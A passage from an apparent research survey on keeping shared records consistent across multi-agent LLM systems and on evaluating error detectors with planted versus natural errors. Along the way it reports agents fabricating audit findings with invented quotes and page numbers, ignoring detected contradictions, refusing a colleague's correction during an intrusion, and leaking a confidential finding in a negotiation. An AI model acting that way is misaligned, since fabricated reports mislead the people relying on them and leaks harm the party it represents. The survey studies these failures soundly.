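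Other differences are deliberate. If Ana's assistant negotiates a room rate with a hotel's agent, the price and dates in their two bookings must match, but the hotel's records should not include the most Ana would pay. Even a single agent may need to track who knows what. *Epistemic Memory Failures in Long-Form Narrative Agents* describes an agent that wrote 90 chapters of a novel in which characters kept asking about things they had already learned. The facts of the story were consistent, but the agent had lost track of what each character knew. Adding key facts with the label "already knows" reduced these mistakes by 73%.

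### Version numbers

A program can detect a missed update without understanding the records. In one common method, each copy carries a counter for every agent. An agent that changes its copy adds one to its own counter, and when two agents synchronise, both keep the higher value of each counter. Suppose both copies start at (1, 1), with the planner's counter first:

| Planner's copy | Payments agent's copy | Meaning |
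|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | both have the same updates |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | the payments agent lacks an update from the planner |
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | each lacks an update from the other |

In the last case, the agents made their changes independently, so the changes may conflict. The counters cannot show whether the changes actually conflict, or which agent is right.

Databases have long used such checks, but researchers have only recently applied them to language-model agents. In March, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) noted that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. By June, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) had proposed a model in which an agent plans its changes before writing them, and another agent can alter the shared memory in between.

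*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong in that interval. Two agents read version 3 of a database description, and one starts writing a program to update the database while the other writes tests. A third agent then switches to a different kind of database and saves version 4 of the description. Without a check, the first two agents save work that is internally consistent but written for the wrong database. S-Bus logs what each agent has read, so it can reject both saves. The agents then read version 4 and redo their work.

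In a test on planning data systems, agents saved work based on an outdated version in 590 of 639 cases without this check and in none of 638 with it. The rule itself guarantees the zero, so the result without the check is more informative. It shows how often agents working at the same time can miss each other's changes.

The log covers only part of what agents rely on. In one workload, it captured 26.1% of the shared information that agents used in a single step. Keeping the log for a whole session captured more, but Khan estimates the true coverage at under 70%. The check also does not examine meaning. When several agents wrote parts of the same text, an LLM judge found contradictions in every result with the check and in 85.6% of results without it. This happened because the check preserved every agent's contribution, including those that conflicted.

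An agent can also rely on outdated information from a file it has read. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, describe an agent that learns from a file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowers the threshold in the file to 50, but the agent still tells a customer that an order of 60 does not qualify. The researchers define an observation as stale if it remains in the agent's context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the source again. Because the source is itself a record, a program can compare the observation with it.

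Their program, Concord, links each passage an agent has read to its source file and to a code calculated from the file's contents. When the code changes, Concord checks whether the edit affects the passage. It corrects small differences directly. If the difference is larger, it removes the old passage and requires the agent to reread the file.

The test used 40 questions with planted changes. Each agent read a false statement in a file, and a program then restored the true one. The table gives the number of correct final answers:

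| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Warning that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When the agent received only a warning, it still gave 9 to 17 wrong answers, probably because the old text remained in its context. Concord's perfect score depends on detecting every change. The tested version watches only one editing tool, so it could miss an edit made by another program.

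When two agents make conflicting entries, someone still has to decide which to trust. In an example from *LatticeMind* (2026), one agent records a new approval procedure from an official policy, while another records the old procedure from an outdated note. The system stores evidence and a status with each entry, so it can mark a claim as "contested" instead of silently overwriting it.

### Agents that act for different people

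The agents in these examples share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) instead studies agents that work for different people or organisations. Each agent has its own isolated computer and private documents, and can communicate with the others only by message. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, which range from preparing legal documents together to negotiating a sale.

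The researchers derived a list of 20 failure modes in three passes:

1. A program tagged events in the records, such as which agents exchanged messages and whether an agent filed its work before a reply arrived.
2. The researchers described the behaviour they saw, then merged and refined their labels until the categories stopped changing.
3. They checked the most important labels against logs of what the agents had actually done. For example, if an agent reported that a document was unavailable, they checked whether another agent had it.

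Five of the failure modes concern finding and using other agents, five concern records, four concern verification and six concern conduct. In one mode involving records, an agent confidently states that something is missing. In a legal task, the lead agent wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report, although another agent in its directory had the report and the lead had never contacted that agent. In another mode, two parties file records that disagree when the rules require them to match.

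Shekkizhar and colleagues do not report how often each failure mode occurred. They relied heavily on automated tagging and ran each model in software designed for that model, so they claim only to show which failures occur. They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, which is their clearest count.

Two of the verification failures involve contradictions that were within an agent's reach. In "detection without consequence", an agent sees a contradiction and acts as if it had not. In "undrawn conclusion", the agent's own records contain every premise of the contradiction, but it never combines them. Two sales negotiations show the difference:

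- A seller's agent estimated that a new billing schedule was worth $650 to $1,150 to the customer and would come with a $900 price rise. It wrote that the customer could end up $250 worse off or $250 better off, then sent the offer anyway.
- In another run, the price rise was $8,450 for changes worth $6,550 to $10,350. The agent recorded these figures but never did the subtraction, which would have shown that the customer could be $1,900 worse off.

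These offers may not have been failures, since a seller's agent may reasonably ask for more than the buyer should accept. In a more serious case, during a computer attack, an analyst's agent had evidence that the intruder was on one machine, but the lead agent had isolated a different one. The analyst pointed out the conflict and asked the lead to isolate the right machine, but the lead refused. The analyst's final report explained the conflict in prose but named the wrong machine in the field for the isolated host. That entry may accurately record what the lead had done, but a program that read only this field would not detect the problem.

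The analyst did object, as did agents in some of the other published examples. A shopper's agent noticed that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait for tents conflicted with a public shipping schedule. It asked for the stock figures, the merchant's agent refused, and the shopper's agent gave up. The merchant had 40 tents and the shopper needed eight. A better contradiction detector would not have helped, because the agent had already found the contradiction but could not force an answer.

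The two failures therefore need different remedies. When a system detects a contradiction but does nothing about it, it needs a rule that stops the action or passes the dispute to someone with authority, as the contradiction gate did for the tax models. When a system fails to draw a conclusion that follows from several entries, it needs a separate check that combines them, which a logic solver could do for the price calculation. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents verified each other's work only when the procedure required it. In one run, an agent had to test a trained model before its release. It rejected the first version because its outputs differed from the expected values by up to 13.77, and approved a later version that matched exactly.

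Records can also match when an agent has breached privacy. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had revealed a confidential finding about who caused one of the incidents, and a judge gave its conduct 4 out of 10. Checking whether the records agree should therefore be separate from checking what each agent disclosed.

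### Right answers from wrong records

A team of agents can also answer correctly while its shared record contains errors. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in healthcare and disaster response in *Right Answers, Wrong States*. They divided the facts of each case among several agents, then gave one agent misleading evidence and added misleading facts to the information all the agents shared. On average across 21 combinations of model and setting, the teams answered 64.7% of questions correctly, scored 43.1% for reconstructing the shared record, and identified the unreliable agent in 14.3% of cases.

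The three scores use different scales, so the gaps between them are approximate. But many questions did not depend on the false facts, so an answer could be correct even when an error remained in the record. The errors mattered more when Wan and colleagues asked for broader treatment plans. 43% of the plans based on records that still contained errors were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record.

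*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often failures occur in a simpler setting, where agents debate the answer to a question. Failures to recover from an error or accept a correction appeared in 94.9% of 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. A high rate is expected almost by definition, since agents that corrected their errors would usually have reached the right answer. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained some kind of error, but only 37% contained a failure to recover.

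An agent may fail to correct another even when it has the evidence to do so. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) varied the message an agent received while keeping its own evidence the same. The agent's answers shifted towards the specific wrong answer in the message, although its evidence was enough to answer correctly.

### Tracing each fact between agents

Version numbers show whether an agent received an update, but not whether it used the update. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, track both. Their program starts with a list of facts that a task requires and the agent responsible for producing each. As the agents work, it builds a graph of messages, tool results and required facts, with links that show who produced, received and used each fact. It then looks for three conditions:

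| Condition | Test for a required fact q | Example with Ana's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing | q appears nowhere in the observed record | the planner never sends the figure |
| Delivered to the wrong agent | q reached agent r, but r is not the intended recipient | the planner sends it to the agent that books restaurants |
| Delivered but unused | q is among the delivered facts but not the used ones | the payments agent receives £1,200 but still applies £900 |

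Many of these gaps are harmless, and an unnecessary repair can distract an agent that was doing well. To estimate which repairs help, the researchers planted faults in practice runs and continued each run both with and without a repair. They then gave each type of repair a score:

score = (share helped) − 0.25 × (share unchanged) − 2 × (share harmed) − 0.25 × (cost)

With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, adding an available fact to the outgoing message helped in 12 of 25 runs and harmed none. With the cost set to 1, the score is 0.48 − 0.13 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.10, so BRIDGE allows the repair. Asking the sender for information helped in only 8 of 52 runs, which gives a score of −0.31, so BRIDGE does not ask. After each repair, the program checks that the fact has reached its destination and restores the original message if it has not.

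On SILO-BENCH, which tests how well agents exchange information, BRIDGE raised the success rate from 63.3% to 75.6% with DeepSeek and from 68.9% to 77.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra. On TeamBench, where agents have separate roles, it raised the rate from 48.9% to 60.0% with DeepSeek and from 46.7% to 52.2% with GPT-5.6 Terra. When BRIDGE attempted a repair at every gap, success on SILO-BENCH with DeepSeek fell to 56.7%, below the rate without repairs, though with only 90 tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

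The evidence for BRIDGE as a detector is weaker. Its best F1 was 69.8% on 562 records of real runs, half of which contained a failed handover between agents. Flagging every record would have given an F1 of 66.7%. It is also unclear why BRIDGE helped GPT-5.6 Terra, because the program skipped all the repairs that use many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for that model. Su and colleagues emphasise that token use rose by only 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but this leaves out the tokens used to look for gaps. With those included, the increase was about 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 50% for DeepSeek.

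BRIDGE also depends on its list of required facts. If nobody specifies that the payments agent needs Ana's budget, the graph will not show a missing link.

### Software and its documentation

Code and its documentation should also agree. *Mind the Gap* describes Masoero's system at Amazon, which looks for mismatches by comparing how an agent and engineers answer support tickets and by monitoring the code for changes.

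In one ticket, a user asked why a long analysis job had disappeared. Using only the documentation, the agent suggested that another process had replaced the job or that the default view was hiding it. In fact, as the engineer knew, scheduled maintenance had restarted the computer, and the restarted job was subject to a time limit that the documentation did not mention. After recording such a gap, the system drafts a correction in under five minutes. A person must approve the draft before it enters the documentation.

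During the 43-day trial, the system processed 499 tickets and found its 92 gaps in these ways:

| How the system found the gap | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Tickets that engineers had already resolved | 34 |
| New tickets | 28 |
| A program that invents questions about the documentation | 6 |
| A later comparison of the two answers | 2 |
| Manual entry | 1 |
| Not recorded | 21 |
| The watcher for code changes | 0 |

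The watcher uses a list that links 21 documents to the code they describe. When someone changes the code, it looks up the related documents and asks an LLM judge whether any are now out of date. It covers only the code on this list, so the zero result does not show that the documentation stayed current, and the method remains unproven.

To test the repairs, Masoero had the agent answer 35 of the original tickets again, using the updated documentation. Three LLM judges compared the old and new answers blind, and a majority preferred the new one in 25 cases (71.4%; 95% confidence interval 54.9% to 83.7%).

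This is reasonable evidence that the repairs helped with those tickets, but it has several limits. In all 35, the agent had not been highly confident of its first answer. The test also reused the questions that had exposed the gaps, so it does not show whether the repairs help with new ones. The system marked all 92 gaps as fixed, but only seven had a correction labelled with that gap in the documentation's history.

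The judging adds further uncertainty, because preferring an answer does not establish that it is correct and judges may favour longer answers. When the same panel compared the agent's answers with the engineers', it preferred the agent's answer whenever it was more than twice as long. Masoero repeated that comparison with answers of similar length, but reports no such control for the 35 repaired cases. One researcher checked the judges' work without seeing their verdicts and agreed with them on 83% of the old and new answers. Agreement was only fair on whether a claim was correct and on which answer was more useful.

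DocPrism compares code with its documentation directly, without waiting for a ticket or a change. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *DocPrism*, found that when they simply asked a model for inconsistencies, it flagged more than 90% of functions (short, named units of code). Many of the reports were about details that the documentation had left out, often for good reason. DocPrism therefore has the model sort mismatches into three types:

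- The documentation promises something that the code does not do.
- The documentation and the code conflict. In one example, the documentation gives the result as the highest index plus one, but the code returns the highest index without adding one.
- The code does something that the documentation does not mention.

The model first summarises the documentation and the code. For each type of problem, it then answers a yes-or-no question and, if the answer is yes, quotes the relevant passages and explains it. An ordinary program discards the third type, omissions. This works better than telling the model to ignore them, which still left the flag rate above 90%.

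Xu and colleagues ran DocPrism on 1,991 functions from 20 popular open-source projects, using Llama 3.1-70B, a 2024 model. Any errors in these functions had arisen naturally. DocPrism flagged 17% of the functions, and human reviewers confirmed 211 of the 337 flags, a precision of 63%. At least 211 functions, or about 11%, had documentation that conflicted with the code or described something the code did not do. Nearly half of the incorrect reports came from faulty reasoning about the code or its documentation. About another third arose because the model lacked information about what the called functions did.

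Recall is much less certain, because the researchers measured it on only 52 functions. They report 71%, but their F1 of 0.77 implies about 83%. Either figure depends on only six or seven faulty functions.

A rival tool, C4RLLaMA, had 83% precision on pairs that researchers created by matching old documentation with newer code. On real Java code, its precision was 8%, compared with 58% for DocPrism.

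DocPrism deliberately ignores missing documentation, which made up most of the gaps in *Mind the Gap*. Such omissions matter more to the readers *Mind the Gap* serves, because a customer whose job has disappeared needs to know about the time limit, while a programmer who calls a function rarely needs every detail of how it works.

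## Whether success on planted errors carries over to real ones

C4RLLaMA was far less precise on real code than on pairs that researchers had assembled. Most tests of detectors still use errors that researchers planted, because the researchers then know where those errors are. Without planted errors, finding the ones a detector missed can take a lot of checking. If 33 of 1,000 claims are defective and a detector flags 80% of them, six or seven defects remain among the 900 or so claims it did not flag, and a person would have to check well over 100 of those to find one.

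Such tests rely on an inference: a detector that finds most planted errors will also find most real ones, and its flags will be about as reliable. This depends on four premises:

1. Planted errors resemble the errors that people and models make.
2. Errors are about as common in use as in the test.
3. The detector's reports describe things that are really in the text.
4. The answer key is right, and a threshold chosen on the test also suits real material.

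### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same models on both planted and real errors. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) had financial experts plant one inconsistency in each of 375 test documents, mostly reports and company filings. Each one took an average of two hours to create and review. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies. In a later post, *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), Kensho, the company behind the study, reports that GPT-5.5 finds 76%.

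Models found a smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones. GPT-5 found the inconsistency in 12 of 25 research papers (48%) whose authors had corrected it in a later version. The best models found 7% to 11% of the errors that analysts had noticed in 45 financial reports.

The financial reports were harder for reasons besides the origin of their errors. Most of their errors were wrong totals in long tables, and each error involved 19 pieces of evidence on average, compared with five for each planted error. The result therefore does not show that a natural error is harder to find than an identical planted one, but someone auditing such reports would still be wrong to expect 64% recall.

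In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions on a larger scale to test automated peer reviewers. A model turned each of 257 AI conference papers into a graph of its claims, evidence and methods. GPT-4.1 then rewrote passages at different distances from the main claims so that they contradicted the original, producing 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. Four systems reviewed the papers, and OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had caught the contradiction.

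For real mistakes, Teo and colleagues used 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn with a comment explaining why. They counted a review as a success when it matched the comment exactly or, more loosely, raised a similar problem.

| System | All planted contradictions | Planted in a main claim | Real mistakes, exact match | Real mistakes, similar problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR (by Teo and colleagues) | 41.0% | 73.4% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
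| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 14.6% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 14.8% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

Teo and colleagues conclude that every system did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. This is true when counting exact matches and comparing real mistakes with contradictions planted in a main claim. But AI Reviewer did better on real mistakes than on the planted set as a whole, and AgentReview did about three times as well on them under the looser matching rule.

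It is unclear which comparison is fairest. A mistake that leads to withdrawal is serious, which favours comparing it with a contradiction in a main claim. But some withdrawal comments only mention something like a flaw in a particular lemma, so requiring an exact match can be too strict. The papers also differed in subject, since half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and all the planted errors were in AI papers. On the 31 withdrawn computer science papers, MLR raised a similar problem 35.5% of the time, which is between its results on planted errors of 28% with one review per paper and 41% with four. The difference in subject may therefore explain part of MLR's drop.

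The planted contradictions were not very natural. Human raters examined 50 of them and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the adjacent sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. One altered paper describes its own method as requiring extensive training and offering nothing new. Teo and colleagues reasonably argue that such oddities should make the test easier. Other alterations could make it harder. For example, changing a technical setting from 0.2 to 0.5 creates no contradiction unless the paper gives the original value elsewhere.

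Researchers can also set the difficulty directly. *FLAWS* (2025), which planted errors in scientific papers, required a model to filter out any error that a language model would find more than about 20% of the time. Low scores on such a test partly reflect the filter.

### What 27 natural conflicts can show

Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, report evidence that models recognise planted conflicts about as often as natural ones. The researchers, who work at China Mobile, took 491 real questions from company logs and paired them with retrieved documents. Only 27 cases contained natural conflicts between documents, so they used a language model to create 282 more by altering facts in correct passages. Thirteen models then answered the questions, and an LLM judge recorded whether each answer pointed out the conflict. On average, the models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts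 and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

With 27 cases, one model's recognition rate has a margin of error of about 18 points, so a measured rate of 36% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 54%. Averaging over 13 models narrows the range only somewhat, because they all answered the same 27 questions. The p-value comes from comparing the 13 models, so it does not account for chance in which conflicts were in the logs. In their equivalence test, Miao and colleagues counted differences of up to 20 points as equivalent, which is more than half the rate they were measuring. The data make a very large drop in recognition on natural conflicts unlikely, but they cannot rule out a difference of 10 or 15 points.

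The two kinds of conflict did differ in how often the retrieved documents supported the claims in answers, at 82.7% for natural conflicts and 68.4% for synthetic ones. A language model seems to have helped identify the natural conflicts, which would favour conflicts that models easily recognise.

### Tests made only of natural errors

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses real errors instead of planted ones, drawn from 18,009 peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model selected comments that might describe an inconsistency, and people checked them against the papers. They confirmed 384 inconsistencies, many involving figures, in 353 papers.

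Models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, in which they had to identify an inconsistency, choose a correction, or match two conflicting figures or tables. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 53.9%. It identified 63.8% of the inconsistencies when given only the relevant excerpts, but 46.9% when given the whole paper.

In a first version of the multiple-choice test, the wording of the options gave clues to the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 27.5% for human experts under the same conditions. Putting the options into a uniform structure reduced the model's score to 34.0%.

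The final questions still state that there is an inconsistency, so they do not measure false alarms. The set also leaves out any errors the reviewers missed, which probably makes it easier than a random sample of natural errors.

Newer models can find many natural errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 errors that had led to published corrections or retractions, and the best model, o3, found 21.1% of them. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 mathematical errors from that collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single reading, and Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and reviews each in depth, found 89.7%.

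The improvement since 2025 is smaller than the gap between these figures. The 21.1% covers all kinds of error, including duplicated images, which o3 never detected. On mathematical errors, o3 had already succeeded 62.6% of the time when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a grader that accepted equivalent descriptions of an error. A model released in 2026 may have learned from the retraction notices, since the papers date from 2024 or later. Even so, a rate near 90% shows that current systems can detect natural errors.

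### How common errors are

A detector's precision depends on how many of the items it checks are defective. If π is the share of defective items, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Semnani and colleagues estimated that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with another Wikipedia fact. Suppose a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 claims, 33 of them defective. It would correctly flag about 26 claims and wrongly flag about 97 of the 967 sound ones, a precision of about 21%. In a test where half the claims were defective, the same detector would have 89% precision.

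| Share of items that are defective | Precision with 10% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% |
| 3.3% | 21% | 73% |
| 1% | 7% | 45% |

All figures in the table assume 80% recall. To reach 80% precision when 3.3% of items are defective, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.7%.

Balanced tests are still common. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a model that checks radiology reports. Half of its 524 test items were inconsistent. RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of those and 0.6% of the consistent ones, which implies a precision above 99%. If only 3.3% of items were inconsistent, precision at the same rates would be about 85%. The 0.6% is also based on only one or two false alarms per run, so the true false-alarm rate could be 2%. In that case, precision with 3.3% of items inconsistent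 would be about 63%.

The share of defective items depends on what counts as an item. Selch and colleagues report that reviewers flagged at least one inconsistency in 17.0% of ICLR 2025 submissions, and in Kensho's analysis GPT-5 found about three real inconsistencies per research paper. The share is therefore much higher for a detector that gives one verdict per paper than for one that judges each claim, and far lower still for one that compares pairs of claims. When Xie and colleagues had a model look for conflicting rules in OpenAI's Model Spec without requiring a witness, its precision was 1.4%.

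Low precision matters less when a person reviews the flags. Lovering and colleagues point out that inconsistencies are often hard to find but easy to verify, and experts told them that checking the tables in one long financial document takes about four hours. An editor might be willing to check five flags to find one real error. But at 21% precision, an agent that automatically deleted every flagged memory would delete nearly four sound memories for each defective one.

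### Reports of errors that are not there

A test that counts only the planted errors a detector finds ignores everything else it reports. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed statement (such as "robust" changed to "fragile"), and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors.

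| How the model received the papers | Papers | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| One batch of three and one of seven | 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Six batches of eight | 48 | 4 of 144 |

Across the first two conditions, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed statements and the same number of misspellings. If plausible errors are harder to detect, tests that use absurd ones overstate recall. But a difference of three cases could easily be due to chance. Also, eight of the 12 absurd phrases were "dolphin choir", so a model that noticed it in one paper could look for it in the others.

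With batches of eight papers, the model invented findings. It reported phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which were in none of the papers, and gave page numbers and supposed original wording for them.

The number of papers probably does not explain the drop on its own, because the model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven, and one more paper is unlikely to have reduced that to almost nothing. The model had to fetch every paper from a link, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to do so. The study therefore shows that a model can write a detailed audit of papers it may never have read. They tested one model and scored one run per condition, so the study does not establish how recall changes with batch size.

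An ordinary program can catch invented quotations by searching the document for each quoted phrase, but this doesn't catch a report that quotes a passage accurately and misunderstands it. When authors tried Google's review tool on papers they were about to submit to two conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most frequently reported problems.

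### Answer keys, judges and thresholds

Documents chosen for a test may already contain errors that nobody has noticed. Suppose a document has ten planted errors and ten natural ones, and a detector flags eight of each, along with four passages that contain no error. Its true precision is 16/20, or 80%. But the answer key lists only the planted errors, so its measured precision is 8/20, or 40%. If the detector found all ten natural errors, its measured precision would fall to 8/22, or 36%.

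Son and colleagues counted every flag outside their answer key as false, which gave o3 a precision of 6.1%. They considered it very unlikely that such flags were real errors. But when Lovering and colleagues had people review the GPT-5 flags that were outside their own answer key, 136 of 196 in research papers were real inconsistencies, as were just over half of those in financial and general documents. The 6.1% is therefore probably too low, but it is hard to tell by how much because Son and colleagues were looking for errors serious enough to require a correction, while the inconsistencies that Lovering and colleagues' reviewers confirmed in research papers never changed a paper's conclusions.

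Human review is also uncertain. Before they discussed their disagreements, the graders agreed on 59% of the flags in financial and general documents and 68% of those in research papers.

An answer key can be wrong in other ways. The clinicians' notes, for example, left out facts from the consultation. Xu and colleagues labelled DocPrism's results by hand because an existing automatically labelled dataset was known to contain many mistakes.

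The judge that compares reports with the key also makes errors. Teo and colleagues tested for this by giving judges reviews of unaltered papers, where any credit for catching a planted contradiction would be a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave credit in 6.9% of cases, about the same as the three weaker systems' total scores on the altered papers. The judge they chose, o3, gave credit in 0.1%. It also recognised 86.8% of MLR's genuine detections, so the published scores for planted errors may be slightly low.

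Mistakes that a judge shares with the detector are harder to notice. If a detector confuses a gunsmith with his son of the same name and reports a contradiction, a judge based on the same model may also confuse them and confirm the false report, which inflates the measured precision.

Measured recall is too high when a model similar to the detector helps write the answer key. Suppose a text has 100 natural errors and a model finds 60 of them for the key. A detector based on a related model might find 54 of those 60 and almost none of the other 40. Its measured recall would be 90%, but its true recall would be little more than 54%. People checking the judge's verdicts could find its mistakes, but not the errors missing from the key, because those never reach the judge.

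A threshold that works in a test may also fail elsewhere. Thresholds for finding omissions in clinical notes, for example, failed on notes from commercial scribes. Some tests supply information that a user would lack, such as the correct originals in VERIMED's test on altered safety requirements.

### What a sound test would contain

Lovering and colleagues tested the same models on planted and natural errors and had people review the unlisted flags, which makes their study a good starting point. A fuller test would include the following:

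- Natural errors from a source that does not depend on a language model, such as published corrections or support tickets, and planted errors of the same kinds in similar documents. Researchers would report the two separately. About 100 natural errors are enough to measure recall to within ten points, but measuring the difference between the two kinds that precisely takes nearly 200 of each.
- Enough sound material to measure false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 0.7% takes about 440 sound claims without a single false alarm.
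- A precision figure recalculated for the share of errors expected in use.
- Review of every unlisted flag by at least two people who don't know which system raised it, and of a random sample of the passages that no system flagged.
- A program that checks whether each quoted passage is in the document.
- A run in which the model sees the questions but not the documents, to reveal clues in the wording.
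- A judge from a different family of models, which the researchers have tested on unaltered documents.
- A threshold that the researchers choose on separate documents from the intended setting and do not change after seeing the results.
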